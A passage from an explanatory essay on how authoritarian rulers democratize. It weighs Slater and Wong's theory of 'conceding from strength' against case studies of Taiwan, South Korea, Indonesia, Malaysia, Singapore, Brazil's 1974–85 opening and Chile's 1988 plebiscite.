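The political scientist Barbara Geddes observed that party officials, unlike army officers, "simply want to hold office", and she thought this made party regimes hard to remove. In a 2012 essay, Slater and Wong accept her premise but draw a different conclusion. A party can allow democracy and still govern if it wins free elections, whereas an army has to give up governing. A party may therefore care much more about staying in office than about how it got there. When it allows free elections because it expects to win them, it concedes from strength.

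The party first needs advantages that will survive the change to democracy. In the Asian cases the main one was a long connection with an effective state that had made the country richer. Growth created a middle class that was wary of radicals and had reason to trust the party that had delivered that growth. Conceding democracy in good times could also remove the strongest complaint against the party, that nobody had elected it. The KMT had this argument ready early. *Symbol of Confidence* (1986), in the government magazine Taiwan Review, presented political liberalization as a product of Taiwan's success in trade. In January 1989 the party flew Samuel Huntington to Taipei first class for a conference and literally rolled out a red carpet for him, according to a 2023 review of Slater and Wong's *From Development to Democracy* (2022).

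The book divides the party's expectations into victory confidence, the belief that it will win free elections, and stability confidence, the belief that the country will stay orderly under democracy. A ruler could have one without the other, for example if he expects to win the vote but fears that strikes or separatists would follow.

Confidence alone gives a party no reason to change. Slater and Wong argue that it also needs a warning that it has passed its peak, and they list four kinds. The clearest is a drop in its vote in elections it controls, since this measures what people think of the party. An economic crisis is a less clear warning because the party can blame foreigners. Protests matter most when they unite several classes and challenge the party's right to rule as well as its policies. The fourth warning is a foreign protector's threat to withdraw its support.

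Timing therefore matters. A party at its height sees no need to concede, and one that waits too long will lose power if it does. Slater and Wong call the period in between the "bittersweet spot". Even then, someone has to decide to open up, and in these parties it was the top leader, who did not need most of his colleagues to see any benefit in it. Slater and Wong's theory thus allows a leader like Chiang a decisive role, and they doubt that an opening always requires the split among insiders that O'Donnell and Schmitter described.

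A ruling party can democratize in stages, which *From Development to Democracy* calls "reversible experimentation" (quoted in Hanelt 2023). Lee's reforms fit this description well. The KMT won the National Assembly before it opened the whole legislature to election, and won the legislature before it risked the presidency. Each election gave the party better information about its chances in the next.

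### South Korea, 1987

South Korea's rulers had less reason for confidence. General Chun Doo-hwan had seized power in 1979–80, and his soldiers had killed large numbers of protesters in the city of Gwangju. His Democratic Justice Party won only 35 per cent of the vote in the 1985 parliamentary election, and a new opposition party came close behind. In April 1987 Chun ended talks about letting voters choose the president directly. In June he named his old comrade Roh Tae-woo as the next president, and huge crowds of students and office workers filled the streets of Seoul and other cities.

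Chun considered using the army. The United States warned him against it, and Seoul was due to host the Olympic Games the next year. On 29 June Roh announced that he accepted direct elections. He also called for restoring the political rights of Kim Dae-jung, one of the two main opposition leaders.

The second concession helped Roh as much as the first. Kim Dae-jung and his rival Kim Young-sam both ran for president in December and took 27 and 28 per cent of the vote, and Roh won with almost 37 per cent. In 1990 Roh brought Kim Young-sam into a merged ruling party, and Kim won the presidency as its candidate in 1992.

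Slater and Wong count this as a concession from strength, because the regime could have cracked down as it had in 1980 but chose to compete. Engelsberg Ideas gives the more common view, that a popular revolt forced the generals to hold the election. Roh did decide under pressure, and he won with 37 per cent only because his opponents failed to agree. But his party had won a similar share of the vote in 1985, so he had a fairly accurate idea of his support. His side also kept the presidency for ten years.

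South Korea's democratization did not protect Roh Tae-woo personally, although his party did well out of it. While Kim Young-sam, whom Roh had helped to power, was president, a court convicted both Roh and his predecessor, Chun Doo-hwan, of mutiny, treason and corruption. They spent about two years in prison before being pardoned.

### Indonesia, 1998–1999

Indonesia is the hardest to fit to the theory, and Slater and Wong call it the most controversial of their cases. General Suharto had ruled for three decades when the Asian financial crisis ruined the economy. Students occupied the grounds of parliament, riots killed more than a thousand people in Jakarta, and Suharto resigned in May 1998. His vice-president, B. J. Habibie, took over, released political prisoners, freed the press and called elections for June 1999.

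Suharto's party, Golkar, claimed 74 per cent of the vote in 1997 but won only 22 per cent in the free election two years later, finishing second. The national assembly rejected Habibie's account of his record, and he withdrew from the presidential race.

Slater and Wong point out that Golkar survived thanks to its local organization and had a place in every government from then until they wrote in 2012. They conclude that a party can concede and do well even if it is much weaker than the KMT was. Liam Gammon, an Indonesia specialist, partly agrees in *Dictating democratisation* (2023). He writes that change was almost inevitable by May 1998, but that insiders from the old regime then ran the reforms and accepted them because they expected to do well.

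This explains well why Indonesian democracy lasted, but less well why it began, since Suharto had lost control and Habibie had to offer something. It is hard to see what evidence could have given Habibie much victory confidence. Golkar's 74 per cent in 1997 was almost useless as evidence, because Suharto had controlled that election far more tightly than Chun had controlled South Korea's in 1985.

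### Malaysia and Singapore

Two other Asian ruling parties had a better record of development than Golkar and did not concede. Malaysia's dominant party, the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO), faced the same financial crisis. In 1998 the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, sacked his deputy, Anwar Ibrahim, had him prosecuted, and repressed the protest movement that followed. Slater and Wong think that UMNO should have conceded then. Instead, favourable electoral boundaries protected the party while its support slowly declined, and in 2018 it lost power to an opposition coalition led by Mahathir himself. After the 2022 election, UMNO became a junior partner in a government under Anwar.

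UMNO's choice of repression was not obviously bad for the party. It governed for twenty more years, while the KMT held the presidency for only thirteen after ending martial law. UMNO also returned to government, though in a weaker position than the KMT did in 2008. A leader in Mahathir's place who cared mainly about the next decade could reasonably have preferred repression.

Singapore's People's Action Party (PAP) has governed since 1959. It counts votes honestly, but it restricts the press, protest and its opponents, and it draws the constituency boundaries. In 2011 it fell to 60 per cent of the vote, then its worst result since independence, and Slater and Wong wrote the next year that it was in an ideal position to concede democratic reforms. The government cut ministers' pay and spent more on social programmes, and the party's share of the vote rose to 70 per cent in 2015 before falling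 to 61 per cent in 2020. Gammon reported Slater and Wong's view that another poor result would bring the party to a fork in the road. In May 2025, under a new prime minister, it won almost 66 per cent of the vote and 87 of the 97 elected seats.

The PAP responded to the warnings by changing its policies while keeping its controls. This is a problem for the theory. Elections competitive enough to reveal discontent also help a party deal with it, so the electoral warnings that moved the KMT towards democracy may help other parties avoid it.

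### Objections to the theory

The most serious objection is that a party's strength may be visible only after it has conceded. According to the 2023 review, the book's definitions of strength and weakness "seem to slide". The PAP is too strong to need to concede, China's Communist Party was too weak to risk it in 1989, and Golkar was apparently just strong enough. If a party counts as strong because it conceded and survived, no case could disprove the theory.

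Slater and Wong can reply that they judge a ruling party's strength by conditions that existed before liberalization, such as the state's record, the party's organization and its earlier election results. By these measures the KMT was clearly strong. The tangwai won about 30 per cent in 1985, leaving the KMT and its allies with a large majority, so Taiwan is the best evidence for their view. South Korea's ruling party was less clearly strong, and Indonesia's was strong only if one counts its organization and ignores the collapse of the economy.

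Critics also say that outside pressure pushed Taiwan to reform. The Hong Kong essay *民主化抑或民族主義化* (2020) treats the American break in relations in 1979 as the turning point, after which the KMT needed reform to survive. Slater and Wong count this pressure among their four warnings. But American displeasure alone had not been enough in the 1950s, when Washington complained about Chiang Ching-kuo's methods to no effect. The Kaohsiung arrests came in the same year as the break. The Liu case probably mattered more, because it put arms sales at risk and discredited the hardliners at home.

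Protest is harder to fit into this account. Wang (1993), in *Ethnic Mobilization and the Development of Political Opposition in Taiwan, 1986-1989*, calls the opposition the most direct cause of Taiwan's change of regime. Slater and Wong write that the KMT conceded "precisely because there was no real threat" to its dominance (quoted in Democracy Paradox's *The Democratization of Taiwan*). Gammon thinks country experts will object that Slater and Wong overstate the rulers' room for manoeuvre, and asks whether these regimes jumped or were "pushed". In Taiwan, the answer seems to vary by decision. The tangwai chose when to found the DPP, and Chiang had to respond. He could still have arrested the 140 people involved, as he had arrested their predecessors, and the KMT would very likely have stayed in power for some years. Lee's later reforms carried a real risk of losing office, but by then the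 party had evidence that it could win.

Finally, some confident rulers lost. The Popular Alliance in Spain expected a majority and finished fourth. In Thailand and Myanmar, conservatives who had overseen an opening could not compete with popular parties, and the army took power again. Slater and Wong answer that rulers need good grounds for expecting to win, and that such an opening is an experiment they can reverse. The theory can then explain why a party concedes and why democracy lasts afterward, but a ruler deciding whether to concede still has to judge his own strength, and dictators often have poor information about it.

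### Former ruling parties in a democracy

Slater and Wong extended the argument beyond Asia in *Authoritarian-Led Democratization* (2020), written with Rachel Beatty Riedl and Daniel Ziblatt. They argue that dictatorships become more likely to democratize when their rulers have little choice or run little risk, and they think the strength of the ruling party matters most for the low-risk route. They apply the idea to nineteenth- and early twentieth-century Europe as well as to Taiwan and Ghana. In Ghana, Jerry Rawlings, who had taken power in a coup, won the presidential elections of 1992 and 1996. His party lost in 2000, handed over power, and won again in 2008.

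A ruling party has less reason to fear defeat if it expects to return to power. James Loxton uses the term "authoritarian successor parties" for parties that emerge from a dictatorship and then compete under democracy. In *Life after Dictatorship* (2018), which he edited with Scott Mainwaring, he reports that such parties became prominent in nearly three quarters of the countries that had democratized since the 1970s, and that voters returned them to power in more than half.

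Loxton attributes this to what the parties inherit. Many voters remember a dictatorship for order or growth, and the party keeps the name they associate with it. It may also keep its local branches, its networks of favours, its money and the loyalty of people who went through hard times together. The KMT had nearly all of these, including a large business empire, which helped it win but also made the contest unfair to its rivals. Loxton thinks successor parties can help a new democracy by giving the old elite a reason to accept elections, but can also harm it by protecting members of that elite from justice and preserving their privileges.

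The KMT won the presidency again in 2008 and 2012 but has lost every presidential election since. In 2016 the DPP's new majority passed a law to recover property that the KMT had acquired under martial law. But in 2024 the KMT became the largest party in the legislature by one seat.

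## Brazil: the military's slow withdrawal, 1974–1985

Brazil's officers could not concede democracy in the hope of staying in power, as the Kuomintang did, because an army cannot stand for election. They had seized power in 1964. In March 1974 General Ernesto Geisel became the fourth officer in a row to serve as president, and set out to liberalize the regime in a way he called "slow, gradual and secure". Brazilians called the policy *distensão*, or relaxation, and later *abertura*, or opening. By the time a civilian took over in 1985, the officers no longer controlled who would become president.

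Geisel was under no obvious pressure to begin liberalizing. The armed left had probably never had more than a few hundred members, according to Koonings's *O “exército político” brasileiro* (2010), and the army had destroyed the last of it by early 1974. The economy had grown by about 10 per cent a year since 1968, according to the CIA's *The Outlook for Brazil*. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1850 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* described an idea then in circulation that the government had beaten subversion and made the country richer, so it could now turn to politics.

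### What power was doing to the army

Before 1964 the armed forces had often intervened in politics but had always quickly returned power to civilians (Castro 2000, *The Military and Politics in Brazil*). The first military president, Humberto Castelo Branco, promised to do much the same. But in October 1965 opposition candidates won the governorships of two of the most important states, and young officers in Rio de Janeiro threatened to revolt. The government gave in. It dissolved the existing parties, allowed only a loyal party (ARENA) and a tame opposition (the MDB), and ended direct elections for president. In December 1968 it issued Institutional Act Number 5 (AI-5), which gave the president almost unlimited powers and let the security forces hold political suspects indefinitely.

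The army, navy and air force were meanwhile building up their own intelligence and interrogation units. These answered to the service ministers in the capital and bypassed the regional commands through which the army normally worked. Two generals told Castro and his colleagues, who interviewed officers in the 1990s, that intelligence men had tried to run operations in their regions without informing them. Junior officers in the units had far more power than their rank would normally give them, and some air force officers came to feel threatened by their colleagues.

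Alfred Stepan argues in *Rethinking Military Politics* that the transition happened largely because the generals came to see the intelligence services as a threat. They had strengthened these services to secure their own power, and then looked for civilian allies against them.

The presidency also divided the army. The Brazilian regime kept fixed presidential terms, so every few years the generals had to agree on a candidate for Congress to approve. Koonings sees this as a main reason why their factions mattered so much. Officers were in effect running election campaigns inside the army. Castelo Branco could not stop his army minister, Artur da Costa e Silva, from succeeding him with the hardliners' support. When Costa e Silva fell ill in 1969, the three service ministers stopped the civilian vice-president from taking over, and 113 generals took part in an internal contest that the hardliners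 won.

Stepan and Fitzpatrick (1985), in *Civil-Military Relations and Democracy*, found another motive for withdrawal in the military budget. At least five serving generals and admirals complained that military spending had fallen sharply since 1974, and argued that the armed forces could lobby for money more effectively from outside the government. American figures show spending falling from 1.4 per cent of national product in 1972 to 0.7 per cent in 1981, but hidden spending and high inflation make all such figures doubtful. In absolute terms, spending peaked in 1976. The complaint may explain why officers later tolerated the withdrawal, but it can hardly explain why Geisel began it.

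President Emílio Médici, whose government had been the most repressive of the dictatorship, chose Geisel as his successor. Everyone knew that Geisel would bring back General Golbery do Couto e Silva, whom the hardliners deeply distrusted even though he had founded the national intelligence service, the SNI. But Geisel's brother Orlando, Médici's army minister, vouched for him, and the hardliners respected Orlando for crushing the guerrillas. They were still suspicious of Geisel from the start, so he was not much of a covert reformer.

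### Huntington's advice

Some of Médici's officials had already thought about relaxing the regime. In October 1972 his chief of staff, José Leitão de Abreu, who hoped to become the next president, asked Samuel Huntington how an authoritarian system could "decompress". Huntington, who later became the best-known theorist of democratization, replied with a paper that officials read in 1973. He discussed it with Golbery in February 1974.

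*Samuel P. Huntington, Brazilian 'Decompression' and Democracy* (Pereira 2021) uses Huntington's private papers to compare his advice with what the government did. Huntington recommended that the regime first settle how one president succeeds another, then bring organized interest groups into a dominant party like the one that ruled Mexico, and only then restore some civil and political rights. He meant these steps to stabilize the dictatorship, and wrote in a note to himself, "Don't expect to elect the President."

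The government did nearly the reverse of what Huntington had advised. It restored rights before changing the party system, and it created more parties, whereas he had wanted one to dominate. Geisel apparently thought that a dominant party would make him look even more like a dictator, and Golbery called the paper "pedestrian".

Some historians, including Renato Lemos in *The Harvard Connection and the Politics of Decompression*, still give Huntington much of the credit. Both Huntington and the generals favoured gradual change under government control, but the generals hardly needed his advice to reach that view. Pereira's comparison is convincing on the specific recommendations, and Geisel said that nothing had come of the talks.

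### Geisel and the killings

On 30 March 1974, two weeks after his inauguration, Geisel met General João Figueiredo, the new head of the SNI, and the outgoing and incoming heads of the army's intelligence centre. According to *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Colby to Secretary of State Kissinger*, the centre's outgoing head said that it had summarily executed about 104 people in the past year or so and argued for keeping such methods. Geisel wanted the weekend to think. On 1 April he told Figueiredo that the executions should continue, but only of "dangerous subversives", and they agreed that Figueiredo would have to approve each one.

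The CIA has released only part of the memorandum, which does not explain how the agency learned of these conversations. But the account is consistent with an interview published after Geisel's death, in which he said that torture had been necessary in some circumstances. Few politicians would say this to improve their reputation. Only weeks before the meeting, his representatives were telling church leaders to expect an end to the torture of prisoners.

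The decision also fits a president who worried mainly about control, because under the new rule the intelligence centre could no longer decide on its own whom to kill.

In October 1975 a prominent journalist, Vladimir Herzog, died in an army unit in São Paulo, supposedly by suicide. Geisel warned the regional commander, General Ednardo D'Ávila Melo, that he would tolerate no more such deaths. In January 1976 a worker, Manuel Fiel Filho, died under torture in the same unit, and Geisel dismissed the general at once. The dismissal was Geisel's most famous act against the torturers. From then on, commanders had to answer for whatever the security units did in their areas, even if they had not known about it. Prisoners in São Paulo benefited, but Castro concludes that Geisel was mainly restoring the chain of command and that human rights came second.

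### Opening and clampdown

Geisel wanted to move the army out of the centre of politics while controlling the pace and limits of the political opening himself. He announced no dates, whereas Chile's military rulers wrote a timetable into their constitution. He later said that he had to fight "against the communists and against those who fought the communists".

In November 1974 the government let the MDB campaign fairly freely for Congress, and the party unexpectedly won most of the Senate seats at stake. The CIA attributed this partly to economic discontent, since the boom was ending. Until then, Geisel could assume that voters would support a milder version of the regime.

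In April 1977, after the MDB had blocked a reform of the courts, Geisel used AI-5 to close Congress and rewrote the electoral rules by decree. Under this "April Package", bodies that the government mostly controlled would choose the state governors and one of each state's three senators, whom Brazilians called "bionic" senators. Geisel maintained that the opposition had mistaken his tolerance for weakness, and that he would have lost the power to liberalize if he had not hit back. He did have hardliners to placate, but the new rules also protected his majority in Congress, which he would have wanted to keep even without pressure from them.

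Six months later Geisel moved against the hardliners. In a carefully planned surprise, he dismissed his army minister, General Sílvio Frota, who had become their candidate for the presidency. Castelo Branco had not dared to do the same when Costa e Silva was the hardliners' candidate. Castro thinks that one of Castelo Branco's own laws made the difference. It limited the time a general could spend at each rank, so by 1977 the army no longer had commanders with decades of personal followers. Frota was also far junior to Geisel, whereas Costa e Silva had graduated in the same year as Castelo Branco.

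With Frota gone, Geisel was able to choose his own successor, Figueiredo, which no other military president managed. Geisel then gave up AI-5, the regime's strongest weapon, which lapsed on 1 January 1979.

Figueiredo sent Congress an amnesty bill, which became law in August 1979. Exiles came home and prisoners went free. The law also covered crimes "connected" with political ones, which courts took to include torture and murder by the security forces. The Supreme Court upheld that reading in 2010. Stepan and Fitzpatrick report that much of the political class accepted the law as a "mutual amnesty", while officers in Argentina and Uruguay failed when they tried to pardon themselves at the last minute. Brazil's officers had sought amnesty while they were still firmly in charge and the opposition also stood to gain from the law. If the CIA's account is right, the amnesty protected Figueiredo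 himself as well.

Brazil's security forces had killed far fewer people than Argentina's, which must have made the bargain easier. Stepan and Fitzpatrick compare an Argentine report of more than 8,000 victims with a Brazilian one that named fewer than 200. They thought the Brazilian count was incomplete, and the army's own figure of 104 executions in about a year suggests they were right.

Later in 1979 Golbery abolished the two-party system. The opposition had gathered in one party because the law allowed no other, and he correctly expected it to break up once it had a choice. The MDB, now the PMDB, had to compete with two revived parties and the new Workers' Party. ARENA renamed itself the Democratic Social Party (PDS) and stayed united for the time being.

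On the night of 30 April 1981, a bomb exploded in a car outside Riocentro, a Rio convention centre where a large crowd was attending a Labour Day concert. It killed an army sergeant and badly injured a captain, the two men who had brought it there. Officers in the security units were trying to wreck the opening by blaming the left for an attack. It was the last such bombing. The army's inquiry presented the two men as victims of terrorists, and Figueiredo accepted this and punished nobody. Golbery resigned that August. Figueiredo thought he was protecting the army, but Castro judges that the episode did much to discredit military rule as a whole.

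### Losing control of the succession

In 1982, during a deep recession, Brazilians elected their state governors directly for the first time since 1965. Opposition parties won ten governorships, including those of São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro and Minas Gerais. Pereira points out that governors command the main police forces, so the regime could no longer suppress protests in these states.

The regime still expected to choose the next president. Riordan Roett (1983) wrote that the planned electoral college would consist of all the members of Congress plus six representatives from each state legislature. Small rural states, where the PDS was strong, would have as many state delegates as São Paulo. But the opposition's gains had made a PDS majority uncertain even under these rules.

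In early 1984 millions of people joined rallies for *Diretas Já*, "direct elections now". In April Congress voted on an opposition proposal to amend the constitution so that voters would choose the president. The army surrounded Brasília to keep demonstrators from influencing legislators. General Newton Cruz rode through the avenues on a white horse, hitting the bonnets of cars whose drivers were honking in support of the amendment. The amendment won a large majority of the votes cast in the lower house but fell narrowly short of the two thirds it needed, because many PDS members stayed away.

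The campaign had nevertheless shown PDS politicians what voters wanted. The party nominated Paulo Maluf, a former governor of São Paulo whom many of its leaders strongly disliked, and a large group left to form the Liberal Front. They allied with the PMDB behind Tancredo Neves, a moderate who took care to reassure the army. His running mate was José Sarney, who had led the PDS until that June.

Koonings reports that the army minister and the head of the SNI favoured a coup, and that hardliners spread false stories about Neves's links to the Communists. Officers who wanted to respect the rules refused to support a coup, and by September the plan had failed. On 15 January 1985 the electoral college, which the regime had designed to elect its own candidate, chose Neves by a wide margin.

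Tancredo Neves underwent emergency surgery hours before his inauguration in March 1985 and died some weeks later without taking office. Sarney, a longtime supporter of the military regime, became the first civilian president since 1964. Figueiredo refused to attend the ceremony.

Huntington wrote in 1991 that the government's control of the process "was never seriously challenged", which is hard to reconcile with the events of 1984. The sociologist Fernando Henrique Cardoso, who became president in 1995, thought that Golbery's plans had played a part but that society had given the process its force. Huntington is right about the period until 1982, when Geisel and Figueiredo could change the rules whenever they lost an election. Cardoso is right about the years after that, when the government had lost the three most important states and eventually lost part of its own party.

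### What the military kept

The military kept most of what mattered to it as an institution when it left power. Stepan and Fitzpatrick, writing a few months after the handover, counted six serving officers among the new government's 26 ministers. The SNI survived with officers in its top posts, although new democracies usually dismantle the secret police early. In Argentina, by contrast, the former junta was already on trial.

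Political scientists have disagreed about how much the military's remaining power limited the new democracy. Jorge Zaverucha listed 17 privileges that the armed forces still had in the late 1990s. Among other things, they kept the constitutional task of guaranteeing law and order, controlled the state military police, and could try civilians in their own courts. He called Brazil a "tutelary democracy", with officers as its guardians, and predicted that they would threaten any government that tried to take these privileges away. Wendy Hunter replied that politicians who compete for votes have good reason to cut back the army's influence, and that officers were finding their privileges less and less useful.

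Castro reviewed the dispute and leaned towards Hunter. The armed forces had not interfered when Congress removed President Fernando Collor in 1992, and they had accepted a ministry of defence that they had long opposed. But Castro warned that a severe economic or social crisis could still tempt them back into politics.

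## Chile: the plebiscite Pinochet lost, 1988

Chile's military rulers, unlike Brazil's, had set themselves a timetable. It required the commanders of the armed forces to name one candidate for president in 1988, whom voters could accept or reject for an eight-year term. The commanders named General Augusto Pinochet, who had ruled since 1973. He lost and tried to overturn the result, but the other commanders refused to help him.

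### Four commanders and one president

On 11 September 1973 the heads of the army, navy, air force and Carabineros (the national police) overthrew Salvador Allende, the elected socialist president. They formed a junta whose chairmanship was supposed to rotate every year. Pinochet, as head of the army, the oldest service, took the first turn and never gave it up. By December 1974 he had the title of President of the Republic. The junta still made the laws and could act only by unanimous vote, so any member could block a law.

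Historians disagree about how much the other commanders' veto constrained Pinochet. Valenzuela (1997), in *La Constitución de 1980 y el Inicio de la Redemocratización en Chile*, describes an extraordinary concentration of power in Pinochet. In 1978, for example, Pinochet removed the air force commander, General Gustavo Leigh, who had opposed a plebiscite on support for him. Barros, in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, argues that the junta ruled collectively. He relies on word-for-word transcripts of its meetings, lent to him by a retired officer. The transcripts show the navy and air force commanders stopping Pinochet from taking over lawmaking as well as the presidency.

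### How the vote got into the constitution

In 1976 the junta issued partial constitutional acts to placate foreign critics, without meaning to give up any power. Barros (2002) recounts in *Constitutionalization without Transition* that the acts started an argument among the commanders about how long military rule should last. The argument intensified after a car bomb in Washington that September killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean foreign minister, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt.

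Pinochet eventually asked for a complete constitution. An advisory council under Jorge Alessandri, a conservative former president, proposed a five-year transition ending in a free presidential election. Pinochet and his closest advisers rejected this, and Alessandri resigned in protest. According to Valenzuela, Pinochet wanted sixteen more years as president. His advisers persuaded him that this would look terrible at home and abroad, so they divided the sixteen years into two terms, with a plebiscite in between to renew his mandate.

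The four commanders settled the constitution's final text in July and early August 1980. Barros regards it as a compromise. Pinochet got his first eight-year term, which began in March 1981. The other commanders kept the junta as the legislature, and Pinochet gave up his seat on it to another army officer, though he could replace that officer whenever he liked. The junta also accepted that it could no longer change the constitution without a plebiscite and that a new Constitutional Tribunal could reject its laws.

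The commanders, including Pinochet, had to agree unanimously on the candidate for 1988, so Pinochet could block any rival. The others could block him too, but if the commanders failed to agree, the National Security Council, which he chaired, would choose by majority.

The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Valenzuela's explains why Chile held a vote at all, and Barros's explains why Pinochet could not change the rules when they became inconvenient.

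### Why he expected to win

Pinochet had already won two plebiscites. In January 1978, by the official count, 79 per cent of voters supported him against United Nations criticism, and in September 1980 more than two thirds approved the constitution. Neither vote had an electoral register, opposition broadcasts or effective monitoring of the count. In Valenzuela's view, Pinochet had no reason to expect the 1988 plebiscite to be different when he agreed to it.

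By 1988 the economy had been growing for three years, after a crash in 1982–83 that cut output by 15 per cent and set off years of street protests. But some people close to the regime wanted a civilian candidate. General Fernando Matthei, who had replaced Leigh as head of the air force, would also have preferred someone other than Pinochet. He said in 1991 that he had backed Pinochet because none of the commanders wanted to divide the armed forces.

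According to a declassified CIA report from May 1988, quoted in Kornbluh (2013), parts of the army had decided that the opposition must not win because they feared a civilian government would help the United States investigate Letelier's murder.

### Why the vote was clean enough to lose

The opposition first had to decide whether to take part in a vote held under a constitution it considered illegitimate. In 1984 Patricio Aylwin, a Christian Democrat, proposed that the opposition stop arguing about legitimacy and treat the constitution as a fact. Correa Sutil (2018), in *Las negociaciones en torno al No y la transición consensuada*, calls this a dramatic change of course. The Communists were preparing an uprising instead. In August 1986 the army discovered weapons they had landed on the northern coast, and in September their armed wing tried and failed to kill Pinochet. The attack strengthened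 him within the army but convinced most of the opposition that force would not work.

In February 1988, fourteen parties formed a coalition to campaign for a "No" vote. The Christian Democrats, who were led by Aylwin when they supported the 1973 coup, joined the Socialists, whom the coup had overthrown. The Communists stayed outside the coalition but eventually told their supporters to vote No.

The opposition got its most useful help from a court that the regime had created. The constitution required laws on elections and parties for the later civilian period. Pinochet's justice minister, Hugo Rosende, argued that these laws should not apply to the plebiscite, which would have let the government run it like the previous two plebiscites. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against him. Eugenio Valenzuela, the judge with the most influence on the decision, owed his seat to the National Security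 Council, in which Pinochet and the junta had a majority. He later said that the plebiscite had to be transparent to be constitutional.

The ruling meant a new register of voters, to replace the one the military had burned. Each legal party could send its own people to every polling table, an electoral tribunal would decide the final count, and the opposition would get free television time. In April 1988 the Constitutional Tribunal also objected to parts of the law on voting and counting, according to *Marco juridico-politico del plebiscito de 1988*, an article from that year. The government could hardly ignore the judges without discrediting the constitution on which Pinochet based his claim to the presidency.

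Pinochet could still gain from a small electorate, because many of his opponents were reluctant to register and he could choose the date of the vote. The opposition therefore spent well over a year campaigning for people to register. By the end of June 6.5 million people had registered, and by the vote almost 7.5 million, or 92 per cent of adults, had done so.

The government would also announce the first national totals, so the opposition needed proof of the real result. Such proof had recently helped bring down Ferdinand Marcos, the ruler of the Philippines. In February 1986 he claimed to have won an early election that he had called, but a count by volunteers contradicted him, and he fled the country within three weeks. In Chile, the No campaign collected results from its own people at the polling tables. The National Democratic Institute, an American organization, spent about $1.6 million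 on the count, the registration drive and other help for the opposition. The American government had encouraged the coup in 1973, but it now wanted Pinochet to go because it thought he was strengthening the radical left.

### Fifteen minutes a night

For about a month before the vote, each side had fifteen minutes of free television time at around eleven each night. The government could use the rest of the day for its own propaganda. After using opinion polls and focus groups, which were then new in Chile, the No campaign chose cheerful advertisements with the slogan "Joy is coming".

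González and Prem (2018), in *Can television bring down a dictator?*, tested whether the broadcasts changed votes. They combined national surveys from before the plebiscite with official electoral data and found that exposure to television increased the opposition's vote. They describe the effect as large compared with similar estimates from democracies. In an earlier version, they also found that firms linked to Pinochet lost value on the stock market after the broadcasts began, so investors seem to have thought the broadcasts mattered. *Voting for Democracy* compared similar people in a survey taken after the vote and found that the No campaign's advertisements moved voters against Pinochet.

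The broadcasts plausibly had a large effect because the opposition had been almost absent from television for fifteen years, but it is much less certain that they decided the result. About 6 per cent of voters would have had to switch for No to lose, and the No side had also spent years registering voters. Genaro Arriagada, who directed the No campaign, called the 2012 film *No* a "caricature" because it told the story of the advertisements and left out the organizing.

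### The night of 5 October

By late September, polls showed the No side ahead. The American ambassador, Harry Barnes, warned Washington that Pinochet would rely on fraud if the vote was close and on violence if he was clearly losing. American military intelligence heard that Pinochet's supporters planned to stage riots, declare a state of emergency and annul the vote. The National Security Archive (2018) reports that a Chilean general had also indirectly passed word of the plot to an election-monitoring group. American officials warned the foreign and interior ministries, the army, the junta and Pinochet himself. The State Department made its concern public on 3 October.

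Almost everyone who had registered voted. Of the valid votes, 56 per cent were against Pinochet and 44 per cent for him, a margin of about 850,000. That evening the government announced that he was ahead and then stopped publishing results. According to a CIA informant, Pinochet's circle wanted his supporters to celebrate in the streets and clash with angry opponents, which would give the army a reason to step in. The Carabineros refused an order to lift the cordon keeping demonstrators out of the centre of Santiago.

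Matthei already knew the real figures because Máximo Pacheco, a close friend of Aylwin's, had telephoned him several times that day with the opposition's count. One of Pacheco's sons had earlier carried messages between Matthei and Aylwin about what to do in case of fraud. Sergio Onofre Jarpa, Pinochet's former interior minister, congratulated Aylwin with an embrace on live television. When Matthei arrived at the presidential palace for a meeting of the junta, he told reporters that the No side had won.

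The commanders met at about one in the morning. Pinochet, "nearly apoplectic" according to one person present, had a decree ready for them to sign. It would have given him emergency powers, which he meant to use to have the armed forces seize the capital. Matthei refused to agree under any circumstances, saying that Pinochet had had his chance as the official candidate and lost. Pinochet asked the others, and they refused too. A brigadier general collapsed with a heart attack from the strain.

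This account comes from informants who talked to American intelligence, and some of them may have wanted to look good to a future civilian government. But Matthei had announced the result to reporters before the meeting, which is hard to explain if he was still willing to help Pinochet overturn it. After that, any commander who signed the decree would have been publicly contradicting him.

### What the defeat left in place

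On 6 October Pinochet appeared on television in uniform, after a month in civilian clothes. He told Chileans that they had voted only on a person and that the constitution and its timetable still stood. He was legally correct. Barros (2002) points out in *Military Dictatorship and Constitutionalism in Chile* that losing even gave Pinochet an extra year in office, since he would stay on while the country prepared for elections.

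The opposition wanted to change the constitution during that year because, until March 1990, the junta could propose amendments and a single plebiscite could approve them. Afterwards, two successive congresses would have to agree. The interior minister, Carlos Cáceres, reached a deal with the opposition and the moderate right. When Pinochet rejected it, Cáceres and several other ministers handed in their resignations, and the other armed services pressed him until he gave way. In July 1989, voters approved the 54 amendments with 91 per cent of valid votes. The amendments ended the ban on Marxist parties and increased the number of elected senators. Aylwin won the presidential election that December and took office in March 1990.

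The outgoing rulers nevertheless kept large reserved powers, meaning seats, vetoes and immunities that they had written into the new system for themselves. They lost them one at a time over 25 years:

- Pinochet remained commander of the army until March 1998, and the president could not dismiss him. He then became a senator for life.
- Appointed senators, whom the outgoing regime had chosen, sat beside the elected ones. Constitutional reforms in 2005 abolished appointed and lifetime seats and let the president remove military commanders.
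- Every district elected two members of congress, and the leading list could win both seats only with twice the vote of the next list. The right could therefore take half the seats with little more than a third of the vote. Congress replaced this "binominal" system in 2015.
- A decree of 1978 gave an amnesty for most political crimes committed since the coup. Congress did not repeal it under Aylwin, but from the late 1990s the courts increasingly ruled that it did not cover disappearances and other crimes against humanity.

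Correa Sutil thinks these rules did more than protect soldiers. The electoral system guaranteed seats to both large blocs, and Aylwin's coalition grew comfortable with it. Its leaders ended torture, censorship and spying on civilians, but Correa Sutil argues that they also ended up consolidating the dictatorship's economic and political model.

Pinochet's immunity did not last. In October 1998, seven months after he gave up command of the army, British police arrested him in London at the request of a Spanish judge, who wanted to try him for torture and other crimes. The British government sent him home on medical grounds after a year and a half. No court had convicted him when he died in 2006.

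### Who chose to liberalize?

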